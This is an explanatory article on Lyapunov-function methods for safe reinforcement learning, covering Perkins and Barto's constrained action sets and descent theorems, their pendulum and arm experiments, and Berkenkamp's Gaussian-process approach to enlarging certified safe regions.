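# Lyapunov stability methods in reinforcement learning, from Perkins and Barto to neural Lyapunov functions

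## What does a Lyapunov function prove, and why would a learning agent need one?

A Lyapunov function is a scalar function of a system's state that is zero at a chosen equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step the system takes. If such a function exists, states near the equilibrium settle there, and the proof needs no formula for the trajectories. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov proposed the method for differential equations in his 1892 thesis. Many engineers adopted it during the Cold War, when they needed to prove the stability of aerospace guidance systems that were too nonlinear for other techniques. Since about 2000, reinforcement learning researchers have also used it to prove properties of a controller that is still changing while it runs.

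In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trying actions. At each time step it observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, incurs a cost and arrives in a new state. Its policy (control theorists say "controller") is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the agent's task as finding the policy that minimises the expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …, where cₜ is the cost at step t and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later costs count. Much of the literature maximises rewards instead, which is the same problem with the sign flipped. The agent does not know at the start which actions lead to low costs, so it has to try some that don't.

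Most reinforcement learning algorithms do not guarantee the quality of control during learning. Early performance is often poor, as Perkins and Barto observe. Exploratory actions can worsen the behaviour of an agent that already performs well, and many algorithms do not improve steadily. Freezing the policy ends exploration, but one may still not know whether the frozen policy is safe from every state, and in general the question can be undecidable. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) say these algorithms are rarely used on physical systems mainly because they reach an optimal policy only in the long term, and a policy from the middle of training may break the machine. A proof that an algorithm eventually finds the best policy does not rule out failures during training.

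### The decrease condition and the region of attraction

Suppose for now that the policy is fixed. The dynamics and the policy together form the closed-loop system x' = f(x), where x' is the state one step after x. Place the equilibrium at the origin, so that f(0) = 0. The origin is asymptotically stable if states that start near it stay near it and converge to it. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, state the discrete-time conditions for a function v on a region D around the origin as follows:

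- v(0) = 0, and v(x) > 0 for every other x in D;
- v(f(x)) − v(x) < 0 for every x in D other than 0.

Both v and f must also be locally Lipschitz, which rules out jumps. In continuous time the system is dx/dt = f(x), and the difference in the second condition becomes a derivative along the motion, dV/dt = (∂V/∂x)f(x) < 0. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) explains how stronger versions of this inequality give stronger conclusions. If dV/dt ≤ 0, states that start near the equilibrium stay near it, but they need not converge to it. If the inequality is strict, they also converge. If dV/dt ≤ −αV for some α > 0, then V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt).

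The standard intuition for a Lyapunov function comes from mechanical energy. The energy of a pendulum with friction coefficient b and angular velocity ω changes at the rate −bω², so it never rises. This rate is zero for an instant whenever the pendulum stops at the end of a swing, so the energy does not strictly decrease there. Proving that the pendulum converges to a fixed point therefore takes an extra argument (LaSalle's theorem), which relies on the fact that the pendulum cannot remain at zero velocity anywhere else.

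A learning agent can use a Lyapunov function v to identify a region of attraction, a set of starting states from which the closed-loop system converges to the equilibrium without leaving the set. Suppose the sublevel set of all x with v(x) ≤ c is closed and bounded and lies entirely inside the region where v decreases. If x is in the set, then the next state x' satisfies v(x') < v(x) ≤ c, so x' is also in the set and the trajectory never leaves. The values of v along the trajectory fall and cannot go below zero, so they approach some limit m. If m were positive, the trajectory would stay among the states with m ≤ v(x) ≤ c. On that closed and bounded set, the drop v(x) − v(x') is continuous and positive, so it has a smallest value d > 0. After more than (c − m)/d steps, v would have fallen below m, which is a contradiction. Hence m = 0, and the state converges to the origin. The sublevel set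 is therefore a region of attraction, and for such a set, checking that v decreases over single steps is enough to prove convergence over infinitely long trajectories.

A one-dimensional system shows the whole argument. Let

x' = 0.5x + 0.5x³, with v(x) = x².

Then v(x') = x²(1 + x²)²/4. For x ≠ 0, this is less than x² exactly when 1 + x² < 2, so v decreases exactly when 0 < |x| < 1. Every interval |x| ≤ r with r < 1 is a sublevel set inside the decrease region, and so a region of attraction. From 0.9 the state goes to 0.81, 0.68, 0.49 and 0.31. From 1.1 it goes to 1.22, 1.51 and 2.46, and keeps growing without bound. The points 1 and −1 are fixed, so the region of attraction cannot extend past |x| < 1. The map comes from following the equation dx/dt = −x + x³ in straight steps of length 0.5. Tedrake works through that equation with V = x²/2 and gets dV/dt = −x² + x⁴, which is also negative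 for 0 < |x| < 1.

Such an exact match is rare in more than one dimension, because the sublevel sets of a quadratic Lyapunov function are ellipsoids and the true region of attraction usually is not. Richards and colleagues simulate an inverted pendulum with limited torque and show that the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the decrease region leaves out states from which the pendulum would have recovered. An ellipsoid chosen this way can only underestimate the region of attraction. If a Lyapunov candidate (a proposed Lyapunov function whose decrease nobody has yet proved) fails at some state, the system may still be stable there.

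### Control Lyapunov functions and LQR

So far the policy has been fixed, but a learning agent's policy changes. With the action u left open, the dynamics are x' = f(x, u). A control Lyapunov function is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and in every state of the region except the equilibrium, at least one available action lowers it. This property is determined by the system and its actuators and doesn't depend on which policy is chosen.

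With an added action u, the cubic system becomes x' = 0.5x + 0.5x³ + u, where |u| ≤ 3. Without control, v = x² stops decreasing at |x| = 1. With control, some action lowers v whenever |x| < 2, since at x = 2 the uncontrolled next state is 5 and the strongest action only brings it back to 2. At x = 1.5 the uncontrolled next state is about 2.44, and every action from −3 up to (but not including) −0.9375 lowers v. From there, an agent could choose at random among the actions that lower v at each state and never leave the interval |x| ≤ 1.5. At worst, exploring among these actions reduces performance, and Perkins and Barto's agents rely on this. When the actions vary, convergence requires slightly more than descent, because ever smaller drops in v can add up to a finite amount and leave the state short of the goal. Requiring a minimum size for each drop prevents this.

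Finding a control Lyapunov function is hard in general. For linear systems there is a recipe, the linear-quadratic regulator or LQR. The dynamics are x' = Ax + Bu and the cost of a step is xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where Q and R are positive definite matrices, so that any deviation and any effort cost something. Provided that some linear feedback stabilises the system, the lowest achievable undiscounted total cost from x is a quadratic function xᵀPx, where P solves the Riccati equation

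P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA,

and the optimal action is u = Kx with K = −(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA. The total cost from x is the cost of the present step plus the total cost from x', so xᵀPx falls at every step by exactly xᵀQx + uᵀRu. That is positive away from the origin, which makes xᵀPx a Lyapunov function for the optimal controller and a control Lyapunov function for the linear system.

Engineers use the same P on nonlinear systems by linearising around the equilibrium and then checking how far from it Px² still decreases. Near zero, the cubic system with control is approximately x' = 0.5x + u. With Q = R = 1, the Riccati equation gives P ≈ 1.13 and u ≈ −0.27x. Applying that controller to the full system gives x' ≈ 0.23x + 0.5x³, and Px² now decreases for 0 < |x| < 1.24. Although the controller was designed without the cubic term, it enlarges the region of attraction from |x| < 1 to |x|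 < 1.24. The actuator would allow a region of |x| < 2.

### Convergence, confinement and expected cost

The word "safe" covers at least three guarantees in this literature, and a proof of one is easily taken for a proof of another.

The conditions above guarantee convergence to an equilibrium. Confinement guarantees that the state never leaves a given set, or equivalently never enters a forbidden one. Perkins and Barto list the two as separate properties, among others such as reaching a set at some time without necessarily staying there. Started at 0.9, the system x' = −x stays inside |x| ≤ 0.9 forever but never converges. The cubic system started at 0.9 does converge, but if the states between 0.45 and 0.55 are an obstacle, it lands in the obstacle on its third step. A Lyapunov function confines the state to its own sublevel sets, but these may overlap the obstacle. If only confinement matters,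 one can drop the equilibrium and use a barrier function. Tedrake's version never increases along trajectories and is positive on every failure state, so a system that starts where the function is negative can never fail.

A limit on expected cost is a weaker kind of guarantee. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) uses constrained Markov decision processes, in which the agent minimises one cost while keeping the expected cumulative total of another under a bound. Suppose the bound on expected damage is 1, and a policy does damage of 50 in one run out of a hundred and none in the rest. Its expected damage is 0.5, so it satisfies the constraint even though one run in a hundred ends in a wreck. A limit on expected cost may be exactly right for a fuel or wear budget, but probably not for a walking robot that must not fall. The word "Lyapunov"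 in a method's name does not show which kind of guarantee the method gives.

### When is a value function a Lyapunov function?

In LQR, the Lyapunov function xᵀPx is also the total future cost. Many reinforcement learning agents already learn an estimate of a similar quantity, the policy's value function V(x), which is the expected total cost from x onward, usually discounted. This estimate is called a critic. If V were automatically a Lyapunov function, training would produce the stability certificate without extra work.

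Take a deterministic system, with a step cost c(x) that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and assume that V is finite. By definition

V(x) = c(x) + γV(x').

Without discounting, γ = 1 and V(x') = V(x) − c(x), so V falls at every step by the cost just paid. With γ < 1, subtracting γV(x) from both sides and rearranging gives

γ(V(x') − V(x)) = (1 − γ)V(x) − c(x).

So V falls only if c(x) exceeds (1 − γ)V(x). With γ = 0.99 and V(x) = 50, c(x) must be more than 0.5. If it is 0.4, the next value is 49.6/0.99, or about 50.1, so V rises even though the cost is positive. The discount weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so (1 − γ)V(x) is a weighted average of the present cost and all later ones. V therefore rises when the present cost is below that average, which happens when later costs are higher on average.

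Discounting can make the optimal policy itself unstable, which is worse than invalidating the certificate. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, consider the example x' = 2x + u with cost x² + u², where the discounted optimum is stable only if γ > 1/3. At γ = 0.2 the optimal action is about −0.62x, which gives x' ≈ 1.38x, so the state grows by 38% a step. This growth is still optimal under the agent's objective, because the discount shrinks future costs faster than the growing state increases them, and the total stays finite. The decrease condition fails here because the step cost, about 1.38x², is below the threshold (1 − γ)V, about 1.79x². At γ = 1/3 the two are equal, both 2x².

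In higher dimensions the condition is stricter than stability requires. For discounted LQR with optimal gain K and value xᵀPx, both now dependent on γ, it becomes the demand that Q + KᵀRK − (1 − γ)P be positive definite. A still stricter version in the literature drops the term KᵀRK. On a two-dimensional example, de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, find that the demand holds only for γ of 0.97 and above, whereas the closed-loop system is unstable only for γ between 0.02 and 0.12. Over the long stretch from 0.12 to 0.97 the optimal controller is stable and its value function nevertheless rises from some states. (Stability returns below 0.02, so lowering γ does not even do harm monotonically.)

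One can also design the cost so that the condition holds. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a known control Lyapunov function W, which someone must supply, and makes the step cost at least a fixed multiple of W. A feedback that decreases W then bounds the optimal value V above by another multiple of W. The step cost is therefore at least some fixed fraction of V, and V decreases if that fraction exceeds 1 − γ. *Trajectory-Regularized Stochastic Optimal Control via KL Divergence* (2026) has a similar condition for noisy systems in continuous time. It requires the running cost to be at least (ρ + η)V − d, where ρ is the discount rate, η > 0 and d ≥ 0. The expected rate of change of V is then at most −ηV + d, which pulls the state back from far away but does not bring it to rest at a point.

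Berkenkamp and colleagues justify their choice of Lyapunov function by saying that value functions qualify whenever costs are strictly positive away from the origin. They argue from the undiscounted recursion, in which a positive cost gives v(f(x)) < v(x). They print the inequality reversed, as v(x) ≤ v(f(x)), which appears to be a typo. The larger gap is that their experiments use a γ-discounted cost as the candidate, which the undiscounted argument does not cover. Their safety guarantee does not depend on that argument, because the algorithm tests the decrease condition on a grid of states before it accepts any sublevel set. A poor candidate would have made the certified region smaller.

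## How did Perkins and Barto make any learning algorithm safe?

Perkins and Barto's method relies on the fact that several actions can lower a control Lyapunov function in the same state. A designer first constructs a small set of actions, each of which lowers a known Lyapunov function from every state outside the goal. The learning algorithm then chooses among them to reduce cost. Because the guarantee comes entirely from the action set, Perkins and Barto can treat the algorithm as a black box. The system still reaches the goal whether the algorithm is learning, exploring, acting at random or following a policy it learned badly.

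Perkins and Barto's contribution was to apply spare descent to learning systems. They trace its earlier use back at least to Kalman and Bertram (1960), whose survey of Lyapunov's method already covered the optimisation of control systems.

Singh, Barto and colleagues (1994) had come close to this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning*, where a simulated mobile robot had to learn fast routes to a goal without hitting walls. They gave it two ready-made controllers that each follow the gradient of a solution to Laplace's equation. Such a solution has no local minima inside the workspace where the robot could get stuck. One controller pushes the robot straight away from obstacles and the other moves it along them. The learner only sets the proportions of the two in each state. In a two-room environment, it took 100 trials to perform as well as a learner that chose raw accelerations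 did after more than 20,000. The raw-acceleration learner also hit the walls more than 200 times, although its final solution was 6% better.

The safety proof of Singh and colleagues does not strictly hold for a robot with limited acceleration, such as the one they used. Perkins and Barto add that mixing the gradients of two Lyapunov functions does not in general preserve the benefits of either. For instance, the two gradients can cancel, leaving the robot with no direction to move in. Huber and Grupen (1997), in *A feedback control structure for on-line learning tasks*, took an approach that Perkins and Barto call similar in spirit to their own. The learner switches low-level controllers on and off, and before learning starts, the designers remove the choices that violate basic safety constraints. This keeps the robot safe but does not ensure that it reaches its goal, which Perkins and Barto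 also wanted to guarantee.

### StaRL: three ways to share control

The first version of the method appeared in a technical report by Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto (2000), *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*. By "stable" they mostly mean that the system enters a target region at some finite time with probability one, which is weaker than asymptotic stability because the system need not stay there. They propose three control architectures, called StaRL ("stable reinforcement learning"). All three use a function L that is bounded above and below outside the target, and two also use a safe controller C that lowers L by at least a fixed amount Δ per time step.

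- In StaRL1, the learner may choose only actions that lower L by at least Δ.
- In StaRL2, the learner may choose any action that does not raise L. It controls the system at each step with probability p, and C does so with probability 1 − p.
- In StaRL3, the learner and C share control in the same random way, but the learner may choose any action at all.

The worst-case times to reach the target differ enormously. Suppose that 20 drops of size Δ are enough to reach it, and that p = 0.99. A StaRL1 agent arrives within 20 steps. Under StaRL2 nothing undoes C's progress, so C needs 20 turns in total, which takes 2,000 steps on average. Under StaRL3 a bad learner might undo everything between C's turns. The agent is then sure to arrive only if C gets 20 turns in a row, which takes about 10⁴⁰ steps on average.

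Learning algorithms do not behave that badly in practice. Perkins and colleagues tested the architectures on a pendulum that had to swing up to a target angle. They used Q-learning, which estimates the cost of taking each action in each state and acting optimally from then on. With p = 0.99, StaRL1 and StaRL2 performed almost identically at first, and StaRL3 performed much worse. After 100,000 trials the order had reversed in tests without exploration, and StaRL3, the least constrained architecture, was the fastest. Its test times improved as p increased, and at best it beat the safe controller's time by about 6%. They suggest raising p towards 1 during training. Any p below 1 still ensures arrival on a given trial, and in the limit the learner is unconstrained. By the calculation above, though, the worst-case wait would grow without bound as p approached 1.

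The conference paper that followed, *Lyapunov-Constrained Action Sets for Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2001), is named after the constrained action sets that the later work kept. *Heuristic Search in Infinite State Spaces Guided by Lyapunov Analysis* (Perkins and Barto, 2001) used similar reasoning to prove that search algorithms such as A* find a solution even with infinitely many states. The 2002 article no longer has a separate safe controller that takes over at random. Its two theorems are about the actions available to the agent and how often it takes the useful ones.

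### The two descent theorems

Let T be a set of target states, L a function that is positive outside T, and Δ a fixed positive number. The state space can be anything, and L does not have to be continuous.

**Certain descent** means that from every state outside T, every available action either leads into T or lowers L by at least Δ. Under this condition, a system that starts in a state s outside T enters T within ⌈L(s)/Δ⌉ steps, where the brackets mean rounding up.

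To prove this, let k = ⌈L(s)/Δ⌉ and suppose that k steps pass without the system entering T. Each step lowers L by at least Δ, so L is at most L(s) − kΔ, which is zero or less. But L is positive everywhere outside T, so the system must have entered T within k steps.

If L starts at 2 and Δ is 0.1, the system reaches T within 20 steps whatever the agent does. Until then, L never rises above its starting value, so the trajectory stays inside a known sublevel set. The theorem does not ensure that the system stays in T after arrival. To keep it there, the designer has to switch to a fixed controller.

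In a noisy system no action may be certain to lower L. The other theorem makes do with a chance of descent.

**Probable descent.** Suppose that L never exceeds some number U outside T. Suppose also that at every step, regardless of what happened before, the agent has probability at least q of choosing an action that has probability at least p of entering T or lowering L by Δ. Then the system enters T eventually with probability one. (Here q measures the agent's randomness and p the environment's. The p of the StaRL architectures was something else, the learner's share of control.)

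For the proof, let n = ⌈U/Δ⌉ and call a step successful if it enters T or lowers L by Δ. A step succeeds with probability at least pq, so n steps in a row succeed with probability at least (pq)ⁿ. Since L starts at or below U, n successes in a row bring the system into T, by the certain-descent argument. The probability of staying outside T for a block of n steps is therefore at most 1 − (pq)ⁿ. For m blocks in a row, it is at most (1 − (pq)ⁿ)ᵐ, which shrinks exponentially to zero as m grows.

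The bound U is necessary for the proof because L may rise on an unsuccessful step. If L could rise without limit, no fixed number of successes would be enough to bring the system back. Perkins and Barto say that such a global bound is unusual in work on stochastic stability, and that they chose it because it is easy to check. A more common condition is the supermartingale property, which requires the expected value of L at the next state to be no higher than its current value. Perkins and Barto left it to future work to develop versions of that condition for learning agents.

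### Energy as the Lyapunov function

To use either theorem, a designer needs an L and a set of actions that lower it. Perkins and Barto's main example is a pendulum with a weak motor. The angle θ is zero when the pendulum is upright, and with unit mass, length and gravity the motion follows

θ̈ = sin θ + u, with |u| ≤ 0.225,

where u is the motor's torque. Gravity's torque reaches 1 when the pendulum is horizontal, so the motor at full strength can hold it only about 13° away from hanging straight down. To get it upright, the agent has to swing it back and forth and build up energy.

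The mechanical energy is E = 1 + cos θ + ½θ̇², which is 0 when the pendulum hangs at rest and 2 when it stands upright at rest. Its rate of change is

dE/dt = −θ̇ sin θ + θ̇θ̈ = θ̇u,

because the gravity terms cancel. The motor adds energy whenever it pushes in the direction of motion. If the energy is exactly 2 and the motor is off, the pendulum coasts towards the upright position and approaches it without passing it. The agent therefore only has to bring the energy to 2. Perkins and Barto take L = 2 − E, and T is the set of states where E = 2.

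Always pushing at full torque in the direction of motion maximises dE/dt at each instant, but the pendulum can stall under this rule. If it comes to rest 13° from the bottom while the motor pushes it outward at full torque, gravity and the motor cancel, so the pendulum does not move and θ̇u = 0. From states close to this one, the energy gained in a second can be arbitrarily small, so no single Δ > 0 works for all states.

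The "modified energy ascent" controller removes the problem. It applies a torque of size w in the direction of motion, but reduces it to w/2 when the pendulum is moving slowly (below 0.1) near a point where w would balance gravity. The reduced torque does not balance gravity there, so the pendulum either speeds up or quickly stops and accelerates the other way. Perkins and Barto built one controller with w = 0.225 and a weaker one with half that value.

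They then had to show that each controller adds at least a fixed amount of energy in one second. Both push in the direction of motion with at least a quarter of the maximum torque, so the gain is at least ¼ × 0.225 × ∫|θ̇|dt. The integral could be tiny only if the pendulum stayed almost still for the whole second. They argued against this in an appendix to the 2000 report. If the torque does not jump during a stretch of time of length d, and the size of the acceleration never falls below some a > 0, then the acceleration keeps the same sign, and the velocity takes at most 2η/a to get from −η to η or back. For the rest of the stretch the speed is at least η, so the integral is at least η(d − 2η/a). This bound is positive for small enough η and does not depend on where the pendulum started.

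### What the constraint gained and lost

Perkins and Barto compared four agents, each relying less on this analysis than the one before. Each agent chose a controller once a second and had to bring the pendulum to rest at the top as quickly as possible, within a tolerance of 0.01 on angle and velocity combined. All four learned with Sarsa(λ), an algorithm that estimates the future cost of each action from experience. They picked an action uniformly at random on one step in ten, on average. There were 25 runs of 20,000 learning trials, and a test trial without learning or exploration followed each learning trial. Trials started with the pendulum hanging at rest and ended after 900 seconds if it had not reached the goal.

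| Experiment | Available controllers | First ten test trials reaching the goal | Mean time in last 1,000 test trials | Longest test trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two energy-adding controllers | 100% | 21.0 s | 35.2 s |
| 2 | The same two, plus constant torque in either direction | 96.0% | 19.8 s | Timed out |
| 3 | Constant torque in either direction | 82.4% | 19.5 s | Timed out |
| 4 | Constant torque in either direction, plus an LQR controller for balancing near the top | 50.4% | 18.7 s | Timed out |

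In Experiments 1 to 3, the motor stopped driving the pendulum once the pendulum's energy reached 2, so that it could coast to the top. The agent in Experiment 4 had to learn how to get the pendulum to the top itself.

Only the agent in Experiment 1, which had to add energy, satisfied the conditions of the certain-descent theorem. It reached the goal on every trial. Its first ten test trials took 25.4 seconds on average, compared with 584 seconds in Experiment 4. The full-strength energy-adding controller takes 24.83 seconds on its own, so the agent started out about as fast as this fixed controller and ended up 15% faster. The agent in Experiment 2 could choose the same two controllers but did not have to, and some of its test trials timed out.

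However, the agent with the guarantee was the slowest of the four in tests. The formula dE/dt = θ̇u shows why. At the end of each swing θ̇ is near zero, so the motor adds almost no energy whichever way it pushes. Over the whole trial, it is better to push against the motion just before the turn. This loses a little energy but turns the pendulum round sooner, so it spends more time moving fast, when the motor can add energy more quickly. The constraint forbids this because L would rise briefly. The agent in Experiment 1 could get part of the benefit by switching to the weaker controller near the turn.

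Experiments 1 and 2 differ only in the two extra actions, so they give the clearest estimate of how much the constraint slowed the agent. The constrained agent took 6% longer. It took 12% longer than the agent in Experiment 4, partly because that agent did not have to coast once the energy reached 2. It could keep pushing the pendulum upward on its last swing and brake near the top.

How much performance the agent loses to the constraint also depends on whether it is still exploring. In the last 1,000 learning trials, when one step in ten was still random, the mean times were 21.2, 21.0, 21.4 and 22.3 seconds, in the order of the table. Experiment 4, the fastest in tests, was the slowest here. Random actions do little harm when every available action is reasonable, so an agent that never stops exploring loses much less performance to the constraint.

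The simulation moves in steps of 0.01 seconds, so it typically overshoots an energy of exactly 2 by about 0.0001. With that excess, the pendulum passes the top at a speed of about 0.014, which is outside the goal's tolerance. Perkins and Barto therefore replaced zero torque with a correcting torque that removes the excess energy, and a physical pendulum would have needed a similar correction.

### How much does "with probability one" promise?

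The agent in Experiment 2 can choose actions that add no energy, so the certain-descent theorem does not apply. For its learning trials, Perkins and Barto use the probable-descent theorem, with random exploration taking the place of StaRL3's safe controller. They set p = 1 because the dynamics are deterministic, and q = 0.1 because the agent explores on one step in ten.

That value of q seems too high. An exploring agent picks uniformly among four actions, and only two of them are certain to add energy. If the agent would otherwise prefer one of the constant torques, the probability of a useful action is 0.1 × 2/4 = 0.05. The article again gives 0.1 for a later experiment with a robot arm, but one action in five is certain to lower L there, so the probability is 0.02. The conclusions still hold because the theorem only requires q to be positive.

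The theorem gives only a weak guarantee about how long arrival takes. L is at most 2 for this pendulum. Perkins and Barto give no value for Δ, but if it were 0.1, n would be 20. Even with a generous q of 0.1, the theorem then guarantees a probability of only 0.1²⁰ = 10⁻²⁰ that a block of 20 steps succeeds. With q = 0.05, this falls to about 10⁻²⁶. At 10⁻²⁰ per block and one step per second, the guaranteed chance of arrival reaches one half after roughly 10²¹ seconds, about three thousand times the age of the universe. The longest learning trial in Experiment 2 lasted 80.9 seconds. The agent was fast because it had learned a decent policy, whereas the theorem assumes nothing about the policy except its exploration. In the tests, exploration was off, so the guarantee no longer applied, and some trials timed out.

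A probability-one guarantee can be trivial, as it is in a noisy version of the pendulum task. In Experiments 5 and 6, random disturbances constantly push the angle, and the agent has to keep the pendulum within about 30° of upright for as much of a 999-second trial as possible. Under any controller, the disturbances alone bring the pendulum into that region repeatedly with probability one, so both agents had the same guarantee. In Experiment 5, every available controller drove the energy towards 2 whenever the pendulum was outside the region, and the agent only had to learn how to balance. The agent in Experiment 6 had constant torques and had to learn the whole task.

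In the first ten test trials, the pendulum spent an average of 287 seconds outside the region in Experiment 5 and 925 seconds in Experiment 6. In the last 100 trials, the averages were 193 and 203 seconds, a difference that Perkins and Barto considered borderline statistically significant. No theorem distinguished the two agents, so the large early advantage came from the design of the controllers. This time, the built-in knowledge did not make the final policy worse.

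### The robot arm

Energy is a natural choice of L for a pendulum, but for a simulated arm with three joints Perkins and Barto had to construct one. They started from feedback linearisation, a standard technique in robotics. Its controller computes the torques that cancel gravity and the velocity-dependent forces, and scales the remainder by the arm's inertia. Each joint then obeys Θ̈ = u, where Θ is its angle and u a new control signal. For this simple linear system, LQR supplies both a controller and a Lyapunov function. With the weights that Perkins and Barto chose, one can solve the Riccati equation by hand. The controller is u = −Θ − 1.42Θ̇ for each joint, and L is the sum over the joints of

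1.42Θ² + 2ΘΘ̇ + 1.42Θ̇².

The goal is to bring the arm to rest stretched out horizontally, where all the angles are zero. Besides this basic LQR controller, Perkins and Barto designed a faster one, a gentler one, and two that fold the arm up instead of bringing it to the goal. A folded arm has less inertia around the shoulder, so it takes less torque to swing. These four controllers do not always lower L, so Perkins and Barto made a constrained version of each. It uses the original controller when L is at least 0.1 and that controller lowers L at a rate of at least 0.1 per second. Otherwise, it uses the basic LQR controller. The same rule would make any controller lower L, provided that the designer already has one that always does.

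For the arm, guaranteed descent implies a time limit. The farthest starting position has L ≈ 21. The basic controller also lowers L by more than 0.1 per second as long as L is at least 0.1, so L falls from 21 to 0.1 within about 210 seconds under any sequence of choices. The basic controller then completes the task in a few more seconds. This bound is about twenty times the constrained agent's longest test trial, which took 10.9 seconds, but it is still short enough to be meaningful, unlike the pendulum's bound of 10²¹ seconds.

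In Experiment 7 the agent chose among the basic controller and the four constrained ones, and in Experiment 8 among the basic controller and the four original, unconstrained ones. A trial's cost combined the arm's distance from the goal with the torque used beyond what was needed to hold the arm there. The basic controller alone had an average cost of 434 over the nine starting positions. In the early tests the constrained agent averaged 445 and the unconstrained one 2,219, with enormous variation between runs. In the last 100 rounds of tests the constrained agent averaged 320 and the unconstrained one 284, so the constraint again raised the long-run cost by about 13%. The highest cost in any single test trial was 2,412 with the constraint and 244,510 without it.

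As with the pendulum, which agent does better at the end depends on whether the agents are exploring. In the last learning trials, the constrained agent's average cost was 353 and the unconstrained agent's was 442. Perkins and Barto added random disturbances to the joints in two further experiments, but the results changed little. The final test averages were 327 for the constrained agent and 308 for the unconstrained one, and their worst trials had costs of 2,488 and 244,580. All five of the unconstrained agent's actions were LQR controllers, so it was hardly a naive baseline. The arm experiments have no baseline that uses simple constant torques, because Perkins and Barto found in pilot experiments that it was virtually impossible for an agent to reach the goal with them.

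The constraint probably hurts performance here because L is based on a different cost from the agent's. L is the optimal cost of the linearised problem, which penalises u, whereas the agent is penalised for the real torques, including those that merely cancel the arm's natural motion. Folding the arm can save torque, but it tends to raise L because it moves the outer joints away from zero. The constrained agent can start folding the arm only where L is still falling fast enough.

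### What the designer has to know

The method works with almost any learning algorithm because the designer establishes the guarantees beforehand. For the pendulum and the arm, Perkins and Barto knew the equations of motion exactly and used them to choose L, build controllers that lower it, and prove that a minimum Δ exists. They say that finding a suitable L may not be easy, and they limit the approach mainly to tasks in which the agent has to bring a system to some region, keep it there, or make it follow a path. The experiments all simulated the equations used in the proofs, so the results do not show how much error in those equations the guarantees would tolerate.

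Perkins and Barto point out that when the dynamics are known, an agent does not strictly need to learn online, because it can learn in simulation, where a crash does no damage. Its designers may still want to know whether the resulting policy is safe. But an agent most needs to learn on the real system when its designers do not know the dynamics well, and then they cannot do the analysis that makes its actions safe.

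Perkins and Barto's proposed solution was a robust control Lyapunov function, which works for a whole class of systems at once. A designer who knows the class, but not which system in it the agent will face, could give the agent only actions that lower this function on every system in the class. The agent could then learn online to suit the particular system. Perkins and Barto conjectured that this would work but did not test it.

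## How can an agent enlarge its safe region when it only partly knows the dynamics?

Perkins and Barto's designer had to know the equations of motion before learning could start. A designer with only an approximate model can often still build a controller that works near the equilibrium, where the approximation is best. Felix Berkenkamp and his colleagues showed how an agent can start from such a controller and enlarge the region where it is safe. The agent takes measurements inside the small initial region and uses them to correct the model. With the corrected model, it proves that a larger region is safe and takes its next measurements there.

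Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems with Gaussian Processes*, did this for a fixed policy. The 2017 algorithm of Berkenkamp and colleagues also improves the policy as it goes. Both methods write the dynamics as a sum,

f(x, u) = h(x, u) + g(x, u),

where h is the designer's model and g is its unknown error. A finite number of measurements cannot by itself limit what g does at the states in between, so both methods have to assume that g is smooth. They express this assumption with a Gaussian process.

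### How a Gaussian process bounds the model error

A Gaussian process treats the value of g at each state-action pair z = (x, u) as a random variable, and any finite collection of these values as jointly Gaussian. The kernel function k(z, z') gives the covariance between g(z) and g(z'). For many kernels the correlation fades with distance, so a measurement at one input provides information about g at nearby inputs but nearly none about g at distant ones.

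Suppose the agent has measured the model error at n inputs, with results y and noise of variance s². Let K be the matrix of kernel values between the measured inputs, and k(z) the vector of kernel values between them and a new input z. The prediction at z then has

mean k(z)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y and variance k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k(z).

For example, suppose the standard deviation is 0.1 everywhere before any measurement, and the agent measures an error of 0.05 at one input with a noise standard deviation of 0.01. At that input the mean becomes 0.0495 and the standard deviation falls to 0.01. At an input whose correlation with the measured one is 0.5, the mean becomes 0.025 and the standard deviation falls only to 0.087. The variance formula does not contain the measured error y, so the agent can work out in advance which measurement would reduce its uncertainty most.

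The safety proofs do not assume that g is really random. They treat g as a fixed function and assume a bound B_g on its norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This space contains weighted sums of kernel functions centred on different inputs, together with their limits. The norm is large for functions that vary more abruptly than the kernel suggests. Assume also that the agent observes the full state, with noise that is bounded or has similarly thin tails. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

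‖f(x, u) − μₙ₋₁(x, u)‖₁ ≤ βₙσₙ₋₁(x, u) for every x, u and n.

Here μ is the prior model plus the predicted error, and σ is the sum of the standard deviations over the coordinates of the next state. The multiplier in the 2017 paper is βₙ = B_g + 4s√(γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ)). The information capacity γₙ is the most information that n rounds of measurements could reveal about g. For common kernels it grows more slowly than n, so the agent can keep learning even though βₙ rises.

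The probability δ in this bound covers all states, actions and rounds of learning together, so the agent does not take on a new risk of δ each time it updates its model.

### A fixed policy

The 2016 method works in continuous time, where the decrease condition is dV/dt = (∂V/∂x)(h + g) < 0. Because dV/dt is linear in g, a Gaussian prediction for g gives a Gaussian prediction for dV/dt. The mean of that prediction plus a multiple of its standard deviation is an upper bound uₙ(x) on dV/dt.

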